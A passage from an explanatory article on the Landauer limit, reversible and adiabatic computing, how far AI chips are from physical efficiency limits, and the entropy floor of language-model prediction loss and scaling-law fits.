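At 50% the procedure has done nothing. The 2012 experiment reached about 95%.

A memory must also keep its bit after writing it. The average time before an accidental jump is roughly t₀ × e^(barrier/kT), where t₀ is the time the particle takes to settle in a well. The bead's t₀ was about a second. A device with a t₀ of a picosecond needs a barrier of about 47kT, or 68 times the Landauer limit, to keep a bit for ten years. A machine can in principle recover that energy by lowering the barrier gradually, but one that discards it loses about 47kT at every write.

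Cooling the memory lowers kT, but the energy used for refrigeration cancels the saving. If the memory is at temperature Tc and the room is at Th, the total energy used is at least Th/Tc times the heat the memory releases, so the minimum of kTc ln 2 becomes kTh ln 2. *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics* (Amir, October 2026) describes a superconducting memory that stores a bit in a tiny whirlpool of current at −269 °C and flips it using an estimated 5 times the minimum energy. If that means the minimum at −269 °C, a perfect refrigerator would bring the total to 5 times the room-temperature limit. A refrigerator that used 500 watts to remove each watt of heat, a plausible figure at that temperature, would bring it to about 35 times. Amir notes that refrigeration also considerably reduces the memory's claimed million-fold advantage over today's chips.

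### Objections to the principle

Some physicists and philosophers doubt that the principle is an independent law. The dispute began with Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that sorts fast molecules from slow ones and so creates a temperature difference without doing work. In Leo Szilard's 1929 version, the demon finds out which half of a box contains a single molecule and lets the molecule push a piston into the other half. This turns kT ln 2 of heat from the surroundings into work, apparently violating the second law. Charles Bennett, a colleague of Landauer's at IBM, answered that the demon must eventually erase its record of where the molecule was, and that erasing it takes at least as much work as the demon gained.

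John Earman and John Norton objected in 1999 that this answer is circular. If the demon obeys the second law, it fails for that reason alone, and if it doesn't, a principle derived from the second law can't be used to rule it out. Bennett conceded in 2003 that the principle is in a sense a restatement of the second law, but maintained that it helps explain why the demon fails. The concession doesn't affect the limit for real computers, which obey the second law.

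Norton's *Eaters of the Lotus* (2005) disputes the derivation of the limit. Norton argued that a particle in an unknown well is still in only one well, and that not knowing which one doesn't give it the entropy of a gas that fills both. On this view, the heat arises when the machine lowers the barrier and lets the particle move between the wells, and nobody has shown that every method of erasure needs such a step.

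A common reply is that the microscopic laws of physics never merge two different states into one, so a machine that brings both starting positions to the same final position must leave its surroundings in a state that depends on the starting position. Averaged over many random bits, this raises the entropy of the surroundings by at least k ln 2 per bit, if they start in equilibrium. The argument covers any method of erasure, so it seems a good answer to Norton, though the bound holds only on average.

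Jun and colleagues ran a control in which they moved the wells in a similar way without reducing the number of possible states. This needed no net work when done slowly, which suggests that erasure requires work because it reduces the number of states. The control can't settle Norton's objection, because the erasures it was compared with also let the particle wander.

In *Waiting for Landauer* (2011), Norton argued that the idealised slow processes in the proofs are impossible at the scale of molecules, because a machine must create extra entropy to keep random motion from undoing each step. If he is right, the minimum is higher than kT ln 2, and operations that erase nothing must also dissipate energy. The bead experiments don't rule this out, because they don't count the energy used by the laser and the rest of the apparatus.

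### Compute, copy, uncompute

A computer that never erased anything would escape the Landauer limit. Landauer considered such a machine, but it would have to record every step, and the records would soon fill its memory. Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025) recounts how Bennett solved this problem in 1973. His computer runs the program forward and keeps the records, copies the answer into blank memory, then runs the program backward, which returns the memory that held the records to blank.

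This needs gates that can run backward. The Toffoli gate takes three bits and flips the third if the first two are both 1, so using it twice restores the original bits. To find whether a, b and c are all 1, start with two blank bits, s and z:

1. Apply the gate to a, b and s. Now s is a AND b.
2. Apply it to s, c and z. Now z is the answer.
3. Apply it to a, b and s again. Now s is blank.

The Landauer limit still applies if the computer later overwrites the inputs or the answer. But if a program keeps its inputs and produces a billion intermediate bits and a 1,000-bit answer, it would need to erase only the 1,000 bits of the answer.

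Running everything twice doubles the time, and the records need memory until the backward run clears them. In 1989 Bennett showed how to trade time against memory. Suppose a program has 1,024 equal segments and the computer saves its state after each one. It can run segments 1 and 2, then run segment 1 backward to clear the first saved state. Three runs have then advanced the program by two segments. The computer can treat that pair as one larger segment and repeat the trick with pairs of pairs, or use larger groups:

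| Method | Segments run | Most states saved at once |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with erasure | 1,024 | 1 |
| Forward once, back once | 2,048 | 1,024 |
| Groups of 32 | 3,969 | 63 |
| Groups of 4 | 16,807 | 16 |
| Groups of 2 | 59,049 | 11 |

### Recycling the charge on a wire

Programs that can be run backward save little energy on ordinary chips, because switching the wires on and off wastes far more energy than the Landauer limit. A wire with capacitance C at voltage V stores ½CV² of energy. Connecting it suddenly to the supply turns another ½CV² into heat in the circuit's resistance, and switching it off turns the stored energy into heat too.

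Raising the voltage gradually over a time t, much longer than RC, reduces the heat from charging to about

(RC/t) × CV²

When t is 10 times RC, the heat is about a fifth of what sudden charging produces, and at 100 times RC it is about a fiftieth. Engineers call this adiabatic switching. The circuit can then lower the voltage just as slowly and return the charge to the supply. To do that, it must still have the information about which wires are charged, so adiabatic chips use reversible logic.

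An adiabatic chip at half speed releases half the heat per operation and does half as many operations per second, so it draws a quarter of the power. Two such chips do the original amount of work with half the power, as Hannah Earley, a co-founder of the London company Vaire Computing, explained to FirstPrinciples. This suits AI, whose calculations divide easily among many chips, but the buyer has to pay for twice as many. Transistors also leak a little current all the time, so below a certain speed, slowing the chip further wastes more energy than it saves.

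### Vaire's test chip

Vaire built its first test chip, Ice River, in a 22-nanometre process, which is several generations old. The chip's resonator, a circuit that passes energy back and forth like a pendulum, supplies the logic with voltages that ramp up and down. Michael Frank, who works at Vaire and built reversible test systems at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1990s, says Ice River is the first chip to combine such a power supply with reversible logic.

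Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives the energy-recovery factor as 1.77 for an array of capacitors and 1.41 for an adder, at 500 megahertz. Vaire's *The Technology of Near-Zero Energy Computing* defines this factor as the energy the logic handles in each cycle divided by the energy it loses as heat. An ordinary chip loses all of it and has a factor of 1. The share of energy saved is

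1 − 1/factor

which is 44% for the capacitors and 29% for the adder. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports a saving of around 30% in a test in August 2025, which matches the adder. A factor above 1 doesn't mean that the chip produces energy. Quantum Zeitgeist wrongly describes the array as reclaiming 1.77 times the energy that a conventional circuit would lose, which would break conservation of energy. The array loses 1/1.77, or 56%, as much.

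Simulations of Vaire's chip had predicted a 50% energy saving, which Clarke reported in *Vaire tips ‘reversible computing’ circuit that recycles 50% of energy* while the company was still waiting for the chip. In May 2025, Kahn (2025) reported a 50% saving from initial tests in *Startup working on ‘reversible computing’ chip for AI*, but nobody had independently verified the result.

The comparison may also overstate the chip's advantage. Quantum Zeitgeist reports that the testers compared the resonator with a standard square-wave power supply. Reversible circuits usually need more transistors than ordinary ones, so an adder designed from the start for low power might narrow the 29% gap. Earley told Clarke that the team had deliberately kept the logic simple and unoptimised.

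All the published figures come from Vaire. Kahn reported that test kits were on their way to potential customers and academic laboratories, but no outside measurements appear to have followed. Science News quotes two outside engineers but doesn't say that either had tested the chip. Aatmesh Shrivastava of Northeastern University called the result exciting but expects the technology to take a long time to become mainstream. Erik DeBenedictis, who runs the computing company Zettaflops, thinks Vaire is much closer to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it.

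Vaire planned a second chip with better logic and was aiming for 1 gigahertz in later production. In April 2026, Peddie's *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips* still described the company's early silicon as a proof of concept. In September, t3n's *Chips mit recycelter Energie* (2026) reported that further demonstrators would have to follow. The company's home page mentioned no newer chip in late November 2026.

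## How far AI chips are from the Landauer limit

One published estimate of the gap between AI hardware and the Landauer limit is about 6.5 orders of magnitude, and another is nearly 20. Both use the same minimum of 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per erased bit, but they count different erasures.

### Which erasures count

AI chips mostly multiply and add numbers. Each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the usual measure of a chip's energy efficiency is FLOP per joule (FLOP/J). Chips can store each number in 32, 16, 8 or 4 bits, in formats called FP32, FP16, FP8 and FP4. Numbers stored in fewer bits are less precise but take less energy to process.

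The figure of 6.5 orders of magnitude comes from *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. An 8-bit operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and outputs one, so a chip that discards the inputs loses 8 bits. Forethought rounds this up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. At the Landauer limit, one joule can erase about 3 × 10²⁰ bits, enough for 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Forethought estimates that today's chips perform 10¹³ FLOP/J, which is lower by a factor of 3 million, or 6.5 orders of magnitude.

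Ten erasures is a low count for circuits made of ordinary logic gates. A standard 8-bit multiplier has 64 AND gates and 56 small adders. If each discards its inputs, they erase more than 100 bits in total, which raises the minimum energy about tenfold and cuts the gap to about 5.5 orders of magnitude.

*Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026) estimates that generating a token takes nearly 20 orders of magnitude more energy than the Landauer limit, counting only the bits in the answer. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 16.6 bits, and typical English text carries about 3–5 bits per token. The paper uses 12 bits. At the Landauer limit of 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, the minimum is 3.4 × 10⁻²⁰ joules per token. The paper estimates that a real token takes 1.8 joules, about 5 × 10¹⁹ times as much.

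Chicago Booth's *How Many Questions Can the World Afford to Ask AI?* describes this gap as room for hardware to improve. But Litowitz and colleagues note that producing a token takes about 10¹² floating-point operations, and ordinary hardware erases bits in each one. Their minimum would apply only to a reversible computer that undid all its intermediate steps and erased only the answer. Even for such a computer, Takahashi and Hayashi (2026) argue in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, the total must include the energy used to prepare any blank memory supplied from outside.

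### Reconciling the two estimates

Multiplying the FLOP per token by the erasures per FLOP puts the two estimates on the same scale:

| Erasures counted | Bits per token | Least energy per token | Gap to 1.8 joules |
|---|---|---|---|
| The output token only | 12 | 3.4 × 10⁻²⁰ J | 19.7 orders of magnitude |
| 10 per FLOP | 10¹³ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁸ J | 7.8 |
| 100 per FLOP | 10¹⁴ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ J | 6.8 |

Using Forethought's count, the gap is about 8 orders of magnitude instead of 20. That is still 18 times larger than Forethought's own figure of 6.5 orders of magnitude, because a chip running at 10¹³ FLOP/J would need 0.1 joules for 10¹² FLOP.

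Most of this difference arises because the 6.5 is based on a chip's best possible efficiency. NVIDIA's H100, a widely used AI chip released in 2022, can do at most 1.4 × 10¹² FP16 operations per joule, so 10¹² of them take 0.7 joules. But chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Litowitz and colleagues cite 45–55% of peak speed for large training clusters, and *The Transistor Cliff* (Constantin, 2023) gives a range of 30–75%. A chip that draws full power at half speed uses 1.4 joules for the same operations. Cooling and other equipment account for the rest. According to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), less than half of an AI data centre's power goes to the chips. That would bring the total to nearly 3 joules, which is close enough to 1.8, since 10¹² FLOP per token is a rough figure.

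Ostrovsky's figures for a whole chatbot reply, about 10¹⁴ FLOP and 0.6 watt-hours, imply 5 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/J. This is 8.8 orders of magnitude below Forethought's limit, but the 0.6 watt-hours include a share of the energy used to develop the model.

### Where the energy goes

Much of a chip's energy goes into moving numbers rather than calculating with them. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, collect typical costs in picojoules (trillionths of a joule):

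| Step | Energy |
|---|---|
| One FP16 operation | 0.15 pJ |
| Moving one bit across a chip | 0.6 pJ |
| Sending one bit to another chip | 1–10 pJ |
| Reading one bit from main memory | 5 pJ |

Reading a 16-bit number from main memory takes 80 picojoules, more than 500 times as much energy as one operation on it. Chips reduce this energy use by using each number many times after fetching it, but language models limit this reuse because, to produce each token, a model needs all or many of its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the data it has stored about the conversation so far.

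*The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token* (Manohararajah and Thangarasa, 2026) compares the energy used for arithmetic with the total energy an AI chip uses to run Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model with 1.7 billion weights. With about 16,000 tokens of earlier conversation, each new token takes 3.6 billion multiply-accumulates (a multiplication followed by an addition). In the paper's simulation of a modern circuit, each multiply-accumulate uses 0.246 picojoules, so the arithmetic for one token uses 0.89 millijoules. An NVIDIA B300 chip used 994 millijoules per token when serving one user and 347 when serving sixteen, so arithmetic accounted for at most about 0.3% of the energy.

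The simulated arithmetic circuit is about 6.6 orders of magnitude above the Landauer limit at 10 erasures per FLOP, almost the same gap as Forethought's. The B300 is another 2.6 to 3 orders of magnitude above the circuit.

For a single user, the B300 reads about 2 gigabytes of weights and 1.9 gigabytes of conversation data for every token. At 5 picojoules per bit, these reads use about 0.16 joules, or 175 times the energy of the arithmetic. Manohararajah and Thangarasa attribute most of the remaining energy to a fixed delay of more than a millisecond per token, during which the chip draws power while its software launches and schedules many small programs. They inferred this from how the timings changed with model size and number of users, without profiling the software.

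This kind of chip is poorly suited to small models with few users. Manohararajah and Thangarasa are also promoting a competing design that nobody has built yet. They estimate that hand-tuned software would roughly halve the excess.

Shrinking transistors reduces the energy of arithmetic more than the energy of moving data, because a wire's capacitance per centimetre hardly changes as chips shrink. Google engineers found that between the 45-nanometre and 7-nanometre generations, the energy of arithmetic fell by a factor of 2.1–4.3, while the energy of driving a given length of wire fell by a factor of less than 2. The energy of reading external memory over a conventional connection did not fall.

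### The ceiling for ordinary chips

Nearly all processors use a technology called CMOS, in which transistors switch by charging and discharging tiny capacitors. Ho and colleagues estimated a practical ceiling for CMOS chips that do not recover this charge. They chose FP4 because lower precision gives a higher, more optimistic limit. Their formula adds the energy of switching transistors to that of charging wires:

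energy per FLOP = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

They gave each quantity a range. The middle values below are geometric means:

| Quantity | Range | Middle |
|---|---|---|
| Q, energy per transistor switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ J | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ J |
| N, transistors switched, and wires charged | 30 to 3,000 | 300 |
| C, wire capacitance per metre | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ F | 6.3 × 10⁻¹¹ F |
| L, length of each wire | 12.5 to 190 nm | 49 nm |
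| V, supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 V | 0.24 V |

The energy per switch is at least about ten times the Landauer limit, because heat would flip a transistor with a lower barrier too often. A 4-bit multiplier needs about 300 transistors, of which perhaps a tenth switch at a time, so N is at least 30. The upper end of the range for N allows for the control circuits that a real processor needs. Ho and colleagues estimated that such overheads increase the number of transistors per operation on the H100 about tenfold.

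With the middle values, the transistors use 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per FP4 operation and the wires use about 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁷, which allows 9 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. Ho and colleagues instead drew random values from every range repeatedly, which gave a geometric mean of 4.7 × 10¹⁵. This is lower because the larger term in each draw dominates the total. The standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 5 either way.

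This ceiling must be converted to FP16 to compare it with the H100. Multiplying two numbers takes energy roughly proportional to the square of their length, so the ceiling falls by a factor of 16 to 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/J, about 207 times the H100's efficiency.

The Landauer limit allows about 15,000 times as many FLOP/J as this ceiling. By Forethought's method, an FP4 operation erases about 5 bits, so the limit would be 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/J. In the middle case, each transistor switch uses about 60 times the energy of one ideal erasure, and the chip makes 300 switches to erase those 5 bits, or 60 per bit. The wires double the energy, and the random draws roughly double it again.

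The estimate is sensitive to the supply voltage. Some engineers argue that practical chips need at least 0.5 volts, which would quadruple the wire energy in the middle case and cut the ceiling by about 60%. But new designs could exceed the ceiling, because it excludes chips that recover their charge, calculate inside the memory, use analogue signals or send data by light. It also excludes the energy used to read external memory, so a chip at the ceiling could still use most of its energy fetching data.

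### The chips of 2026

NVIDIA's Rubin chip is now in full production. NVIDIA gives its peak speed as 4 × 10¹⁵ FP16 operations a second, 17.5 × 10¹⁵ in FP8 and 35 × 10¹⁵ in FP4. (It also advertises 50 × 10¹⁵ in FP4 for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip can skip zeros.) The power draw depends on how the chip is set up. AgentWiki's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin*, an unofficial source, puts it at about 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts, which gives:

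| Format | Rubin, FLOP/J | CMOS ceiling, FLOP/J | Remaining gain factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 1.7–2.2 × 10¹² | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ | 130–170 |
| FP4 | 1.5–1.9 × 10¹³ | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | 240–310 |

The gap between NVIDIA's Rubin chip and the CMOS ceiling is still about as large as the factor of 207 that Ho and colleagues estimated for the H100. In FP8, Rubin reaches 0.8–1.0 × 10¹³ FLOP/J, so Forethought's efficiency figure for 2025 also fits the best chips of 2026, and the gap to Forethought's Landauer limit is still about 6.5 orders of magnitude. NVIDIA says a 100-megawatt site can run 40,000 Rubin chips, or one per 2.5 kilowatts. If every chip runs at peak speed, the whole site performs 1.4 × 10¹³ FP4 operations per joule.

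### How long the gains could last

Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that efficiency had doubled about every two years. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) repeats the 40% but gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which would mean only 29% a year. It also says that the B200 of 2024 does roughly three times as much computation per watt as the A100 of 2020, a gain of 32% a year. Starting from Rubin, the two doubling times give the following:

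| Limit | Gain over Rubin | Years at 2.0 per doubling | Years at 2.7 per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMOS ceiling, low estimate | 55 | 12 | 16 |
| CMOS ceiling, central estimate | 280 | 16 | 22 |
| CMOS ceiling, high estimate | 1,400 | 21 | 28 |
| Landauer limit, 10 erasures per FP8 operation | 3.5 million | 43 | 59 |

The low and high estimates are one standard deviation below and above the central estimate. On the central estimate, ordinary chips would reach their ceiling between about 2042 and 2048. No known CMOS design could continue the trend to the Landauer limit, so the last row only shows how distant that limit is.

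The trend may not last. Some past gains came from shorter number formats, and Epoch AI says these can shrink little or no further now that chips use 8 or 4 bits. From the H100 to Rubin, FP16 efficiency rose by only 5–12% a year. At 12% a year, the remaining gain of roughly 130 times in FP16 efficiency would take more than 40 years. These FP16 rates understate progress, though, because NVIDIA now designs its chips mainly for shorter formats.

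Chips can also become more useful without doing more FLOP per joule. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The agent measure includes memory and communication between chips as well as calculation speed. NVIDIA claims that Rubin systems produce up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt as the previous generation, based on one model and settings NVIDIA chose.

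### Electricity and the number of chips

Ordinary chips that reached the CMOS ceiling could not do more calculations per joule, but companies could still buy more chips and electricity. Ho and colleagues estimate that an H100 costing $30,000 uses about $3,000 of electricity over five years. Energy matters more as chips get cheaper, because the cost of electricity sets a minimum price for computation.

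A training run of 10²⁹ FLOP, about 200 times the largest known run, would use about 20 terawatt-hours of electricity at the H100's peak efficiency, which would cost $2 billion at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. At the CMOS ceiling, the electricity would cost about $10 million. Real runs would use several times more electricity in both cases.

Forethought estimates that the energy available to AI chips could grow by about 5 orders of magnitude on Earth, as AI's share of electricity rises 100-fold and solar power increases energy capture 3,000-fold. For the 100-fold rise, Forethought assumes that AI chips use only 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity. Ostrovsky now estimates that AI uses a few percent of American power, so much of that rise has already happened in the United States.

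### Forethought's estimate for software

Better software can produce the same model with fewer FLOP. Forethought estimates that it could raise effective compute by about 12 orders of magnitude, more than its estimates for chip efficiency or for chip production on Earth. The estimate has two parts:

- A person's learning over a lifetime takes about 10²⁴ FLOP, while Forethought assumed that training GPT-6 would take 10²⁹. If each FLOP is equally useful in both, AI training is 5 orders of magnitude less efficient.
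- Better data and better algorithms than the brain's could add another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude.

The total is 9 to 15, and 12 is the midpoint.

Forethought got the GPT-6 figure by assuming that compute would grow as much from GPT-4 to GPT-6 as it did from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Using that figure instead reduces the first part from 5 to 2.7 and the total to about 7–13. Forethought also says that a FLOP in GPT-6 might be more or less useful than one in the brain.

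The figure for human learning is uncertain too. It corresponds to a brain doing about 10¹⁵ operations a second for 30 years, and published estimates of the brain's speed differ by several orders of magnitude. The figure also omits evolution, which gave the brain much of its structure before birth, whereas developers usually train a large language model from random weights.

The second part is a judgement about how much better than the brain a learning system could be, and it is not derived from physics or mathematics. Forethought calls the whole analysis a rough research note and warns that diminishing returns or regulation could slow progress long before it reaches any physical limit.

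## The entropy floor under language-model loss

The Landauer limit applies to the machines that run a language model, but the model's prediction loss also has a theoretical lower bound, the entropy rate of the text. Nobody knows its value, and some researchers think it could be close to zero for very long texts.

### Entropy plus divergence

Suppose that only three words can follow "The dog", and that a model misjudges how often two of them do. The cost of a word, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of 1 divided by its probability:

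| Next word | True probability | Model's probability | Cost at true probability | Cost at model's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| barked | 50% | 25% | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| slept | 25% | 25% | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| ran | 25% | 50% | 2 bits | 1 bit |

"Barked" turns up half the time and the other two words a quarter of the time each, so the model's prediction loss is 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.75 bits. A model that knew the true probabilities would score 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits, which is the entropy. The remaining 0.25 bits measure how far the model's probabilities diverge from the true ones. In general, with p for the true probabilities and q for the model's,

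Σ p log(1/q) = Σ p log(1/p) + Σ p log(p/q)

prediction loss = entropy + divergence

The divergence is zero if the model's probabilities are exactly right and positive otherwise. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) applies the same split to real text by averaging both terms over every position.

The true probabilities are known in the toy example but not for real text. Almost any passage longer than a sentence or two occurs only once, so nobody can count what tends to follow it. Researchers can measure only the sum of the two terms, so every measured prediction loss is an upper bound on the entropy.

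A model's own confidence doesn't reveal the split either, even if the model is well calibrated. A model is calibrated if words it gives a 70% chance come next 70% of the time. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that correcting the calibration of 45 public models lowered their prediction loss by less than 0.34%, so these models are already nearly calibrated. But a model that ignored the context and always gave each word its overall frequency in English would also be perfectly calibrated, and its prediction loss would be far above the entropy.

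### Guesses and bets

In 1951 Claude Shannon estimated the entropy of English by having people predict text. A reader saw a passage from a book and guessed the next character (one of 26 letters or a space) until they got it right. Shannon recorded how many guesses each character took.

Suppose a reader guesses each character of a text until right, succeeding on the first guess 80% of the time, on the second 10%, and on the third and fourth 5% each. The entropy of these guess counts is 1.02 bits. An identical reader could rebuild the text from the counts, so the text has at most 1.02 bits of entropy per character. The same distribution of counts would appear if 70% of the characters were certain, 10% were an even choice between two, and 20% were an even choice among four. That mixture has an entropy of 0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.5 bits per character, the lowest possible for these counts if the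 reader always guesses characters in order of likelihood.

Shannon's data put the entropy of English at 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character, given 100 characters of context. Characters drawn uniformly at random from the 26 letters and the space would carry 4.75 bits each.

In 1978 Thomas Cover and Roger King replaced the guesses with bets. Their subjects divided their money among the 27 possible characters, and the stake on the right one paid 27 for 1. A subject who put 40% on the right character every time would multiply the money by 10.8 at each step, and the entropy estimate would be

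log₂ 27 − log₂ 10.8 = 1.32 bits

A model that gives the right character a probability of 40% has a prediction loss of log₂(1/0.40), or about 1.32 bits. The subjects' combined betting results gave an estimate of about 1.25 to 1.35 bits per character. Someone who bets badly earns less, which raises the estimate, so the method gives an upper bound on the entropy. This bound is tighter than one from guessing because a bet records how sure the subject was.

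Training a language model amounts to playing Cover and King's game over trillions of tokens. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3.3-70B had a loss of 2.56 nats per token, or 3.7 bits, on 925 Reddit stories. At 3–4 characters per token, this is 0.9–1.2 bits per character, slightly better than the human bettors' result.

On ordinary web pages, the best models now score about 0.5 bits per character, below the 0.6 at the bottom of Shannon's range. This doesn't contradict his experiment, because his readers saw at most 100 characters and the models are given thousands. His text also came from a biography of Thomas Jefferson, which is a different kind of text from a web page. Finally, the 0.6 figure assumes that readers always guess in the best order, and when they don't, the text looks less predictable than it is.

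Zhong and colleagues also tried to explain the entropy by how stories are organised. They had an AI model split each story into at most four coherent chunks, then keep splitting the chunks down to single tokens. If every way of splitting were equally likely, the resulting tree would have an entropy of about 2.5 nats per token, close to the 2.56 they had measured. But a tree entropy that high would leave almost none for the choice of words, even though two stories with the same tree can have entirely different words. Real trees therefore probably have much less entropy than random ones with similar chunk sizes.

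### The constant in the scaling law

The best-known figure for the floor comes from a curve. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted their results with

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the prediction loss, N the number of weights in the model, and D the number of tokens it trained on. The other letters are constants, including E, the fitted floor, which is 1.69 nats per token. For their largest model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the size term is 0.08 and the data term 0.16, for a total loss of 1.94 including the floor. A model with a thousand times the weights and a thousand times the data would need about a million times the computation, and the formula predicts a loss of 1.72 for it.

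E is where the curve ends up when both terms vanish, and no experiment comes near that point. Quite different floors can fit the same results. Take two made-up curves, in which x is the scale of training:

| Scale x | 1.7 + 0.5/x^0.30 | 1.6 + 0.6/x^0.22 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 10 | 1.95 | 1.96 |
| 100 | 1.83 | 1.82 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.71 | 1.63 |
| unlimited | 1.70 | 1.60 |

Over the first hundredfold increase, the curves never differ by more than 0.7%. Scaling-law fits are typically off by about 1% on individual runs, so an experimenter with results only from that range couldn't tell which floor was right.

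E also includes the loss from every shortcoming that more weights and data don't fix, such as a short context or a flaw in the training method. In the terms used for motors and solar cells, E is an estimate of a practical limit for one recipe, and the theoretical bound, the entropy itself, may be lower.

The value per token depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. On a collection of old poetry, the tokenizer of one small model, OLMo 2, produces tokens averaging 3.93 characters, and a tokenizer from the research group EleutherAI produces tokens averaging 3.59. Two models that predicted the poems equally well would differ by 9% in loss per token, only because longer tokens contain more text to predict. Careful comparisons therefore use bits per character or per byte, which are nearly the same for English. If Hoffmann's tokens averaged 4 to 4.8 characters, 1.69 nats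 per token is 0.5–0.6 bits per character.

The floor also depends on the data. The same formula fitted to models of computer code gives a floor of 0.22 nats per token, about an eighth of Hoffmann's. Code's strict syntax and frequent repetition may explain the difference, though the two studies also used different tokenizers.

Longer contexts lower the floor too, since the reader has more to go on. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, model the entropy of the next token, given the n tokens before it, as

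Hₙ − H∞ ∝ 1/n^γ

H∞ is the entropy rate. Models were trained and their prediction loss measured at each n, which gave a γ of 0.27 for Wikipedia articles and 0.33 for short stories written by AI. With these exponents, ten times as much context removes about half of the excess loss over the entropy rate.

Their theory links this to the amount of training data. The correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance between them, roughly as 1/n^c. A dataset of D tokens has random noise of about 1/√D, so a model can learn to use an earlier token only if its correlation stands out from that noise, which limits it to distances of about D^(1/2c). Putting that distance into the formula for Hₙ gives

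prediction loss − H∞ ∝ 1/D^(γ/2c)

The predicted slope matched the slopes measured when training small models on both datasets. On this account, more data helps mainly because the model learns to use context from further back. The theory predicts how fast the loss approaches H∞ but not the value of H∞.

### Whether the curve levels off

Shannon thought the entropy per character had nearly levelled off by about 100 characters of context. In 1990 Wolfgang Hilberg argued that the same data fit a decline inversely proportional to the square root of the context length. If that decline continued forever, the entropy rate would be zero, and a reader who had seen enough of a text could predict the rest almost perfectly.

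In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2026) estimated upper bounds on this entropy using contexts of up to about 10,000 characters. They ran real text through four models: OLMo 2 1B, Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen3 8B, and a model with 1.7 billion weights that they trained themselves. From the probability each model gave to the actual next token, they calculated a code length, the number of bits needed to encode that token using the model's predictions. The average code length at a given context length is the model's prediction loss, so it is an upper bound on the entropy at that length.

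On C4, a large collection of web pages, the code length was still falling at 10,000 characters and showed no sign of levelling off. Three of the four models agreed almost exactly beyond 1,000 characters. The fourth, the researchers' own, had at most a hundredth as much training data and did somewhat worse, but its curve had a similar shape. The code length for English Wikipedia also kept falling, though more slowly than for C4. Poetry had much longer code lengths, which seemed to level off.

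The floor is the value at which the curve levels off. If the next character depended only on the previous 500, for example, a perfect predictor would gain nothing from seeing more, and its curve would be flat from there on. A curve that keeps falling means either that it levels off at a longer context and a lower value, or that it never levels off. The decline is much slower than under Hilberg's rule, which would cut the entropy tenfold between 100 and 10,000 characters.

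However, a falling code length does not prove that the entropy is falling, because an imperfect model might use the extra context to make up for things it should have learned in training. Scheibner and colleagues partly address this with a measurement that uses no model. They counted how often each pair of characters appears at a given distance in the C4 pages, and found that characters thousands of places apart still carry a little information about each other. This information shrinks slowly, in proportion to distance to the power −0.12.

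Distant text may be correlated with the next word only indirectly, because it reveals the topic, the author and the style. In that case the curve would eventually flatten, once the model had enough context to identify them. Since it hasn't flattened yet, Scheibner and colleagues infer that the entropy remaining once topic and style are known is less than half a bit per character.

The difference between poetry and web pages may also reflect how much similar text the models trained on. The researchers saw a related effect in their own model during training. Its code lengths at short contexts soon approached their final values, but those at long contexts improved much more slowly. A floor fitted to small or briefly trained models may therefore miss gains that only long training brings.

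### A formula with almost no floor

Fitting a different formula to the same results can lower the estimated floor to almost zero. In *Scaling Laws for Code*, Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained 117 models on computer code, with 0.2 to 3.8 billion weights and 2 to 128 billion training tokens. They measured prediction loss on 6.3 million tokens of private company code that was not in the training data. Hoffmann's formula gave a floor of 0.22 nats per token. Farseer, a newer formula whose exponents change with model size, gave a floor of 0.0000008.

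Farseer fitted slightly better than Hoffmann's formula, with an average error of 0.82% instead of 1.03%. On three larger training runs outside the range of the fit, Farseer's predictions were within about 1% of the actual loss, while Hoffmann's formula overestimated it by 1.7–3.5%. At the best of the three settings, the loss was 0.2538. Farseer had predicted 0.2535 and Hoffmann's formula 0.2623.

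That supports Farseer as a description of models near the tested sizes. Its limit is much harder to believe. With unlimited training data, the two fitted formulas give these values:

| Weights in the model | Hoffmann's formula | Farseer |
|---|---|---|
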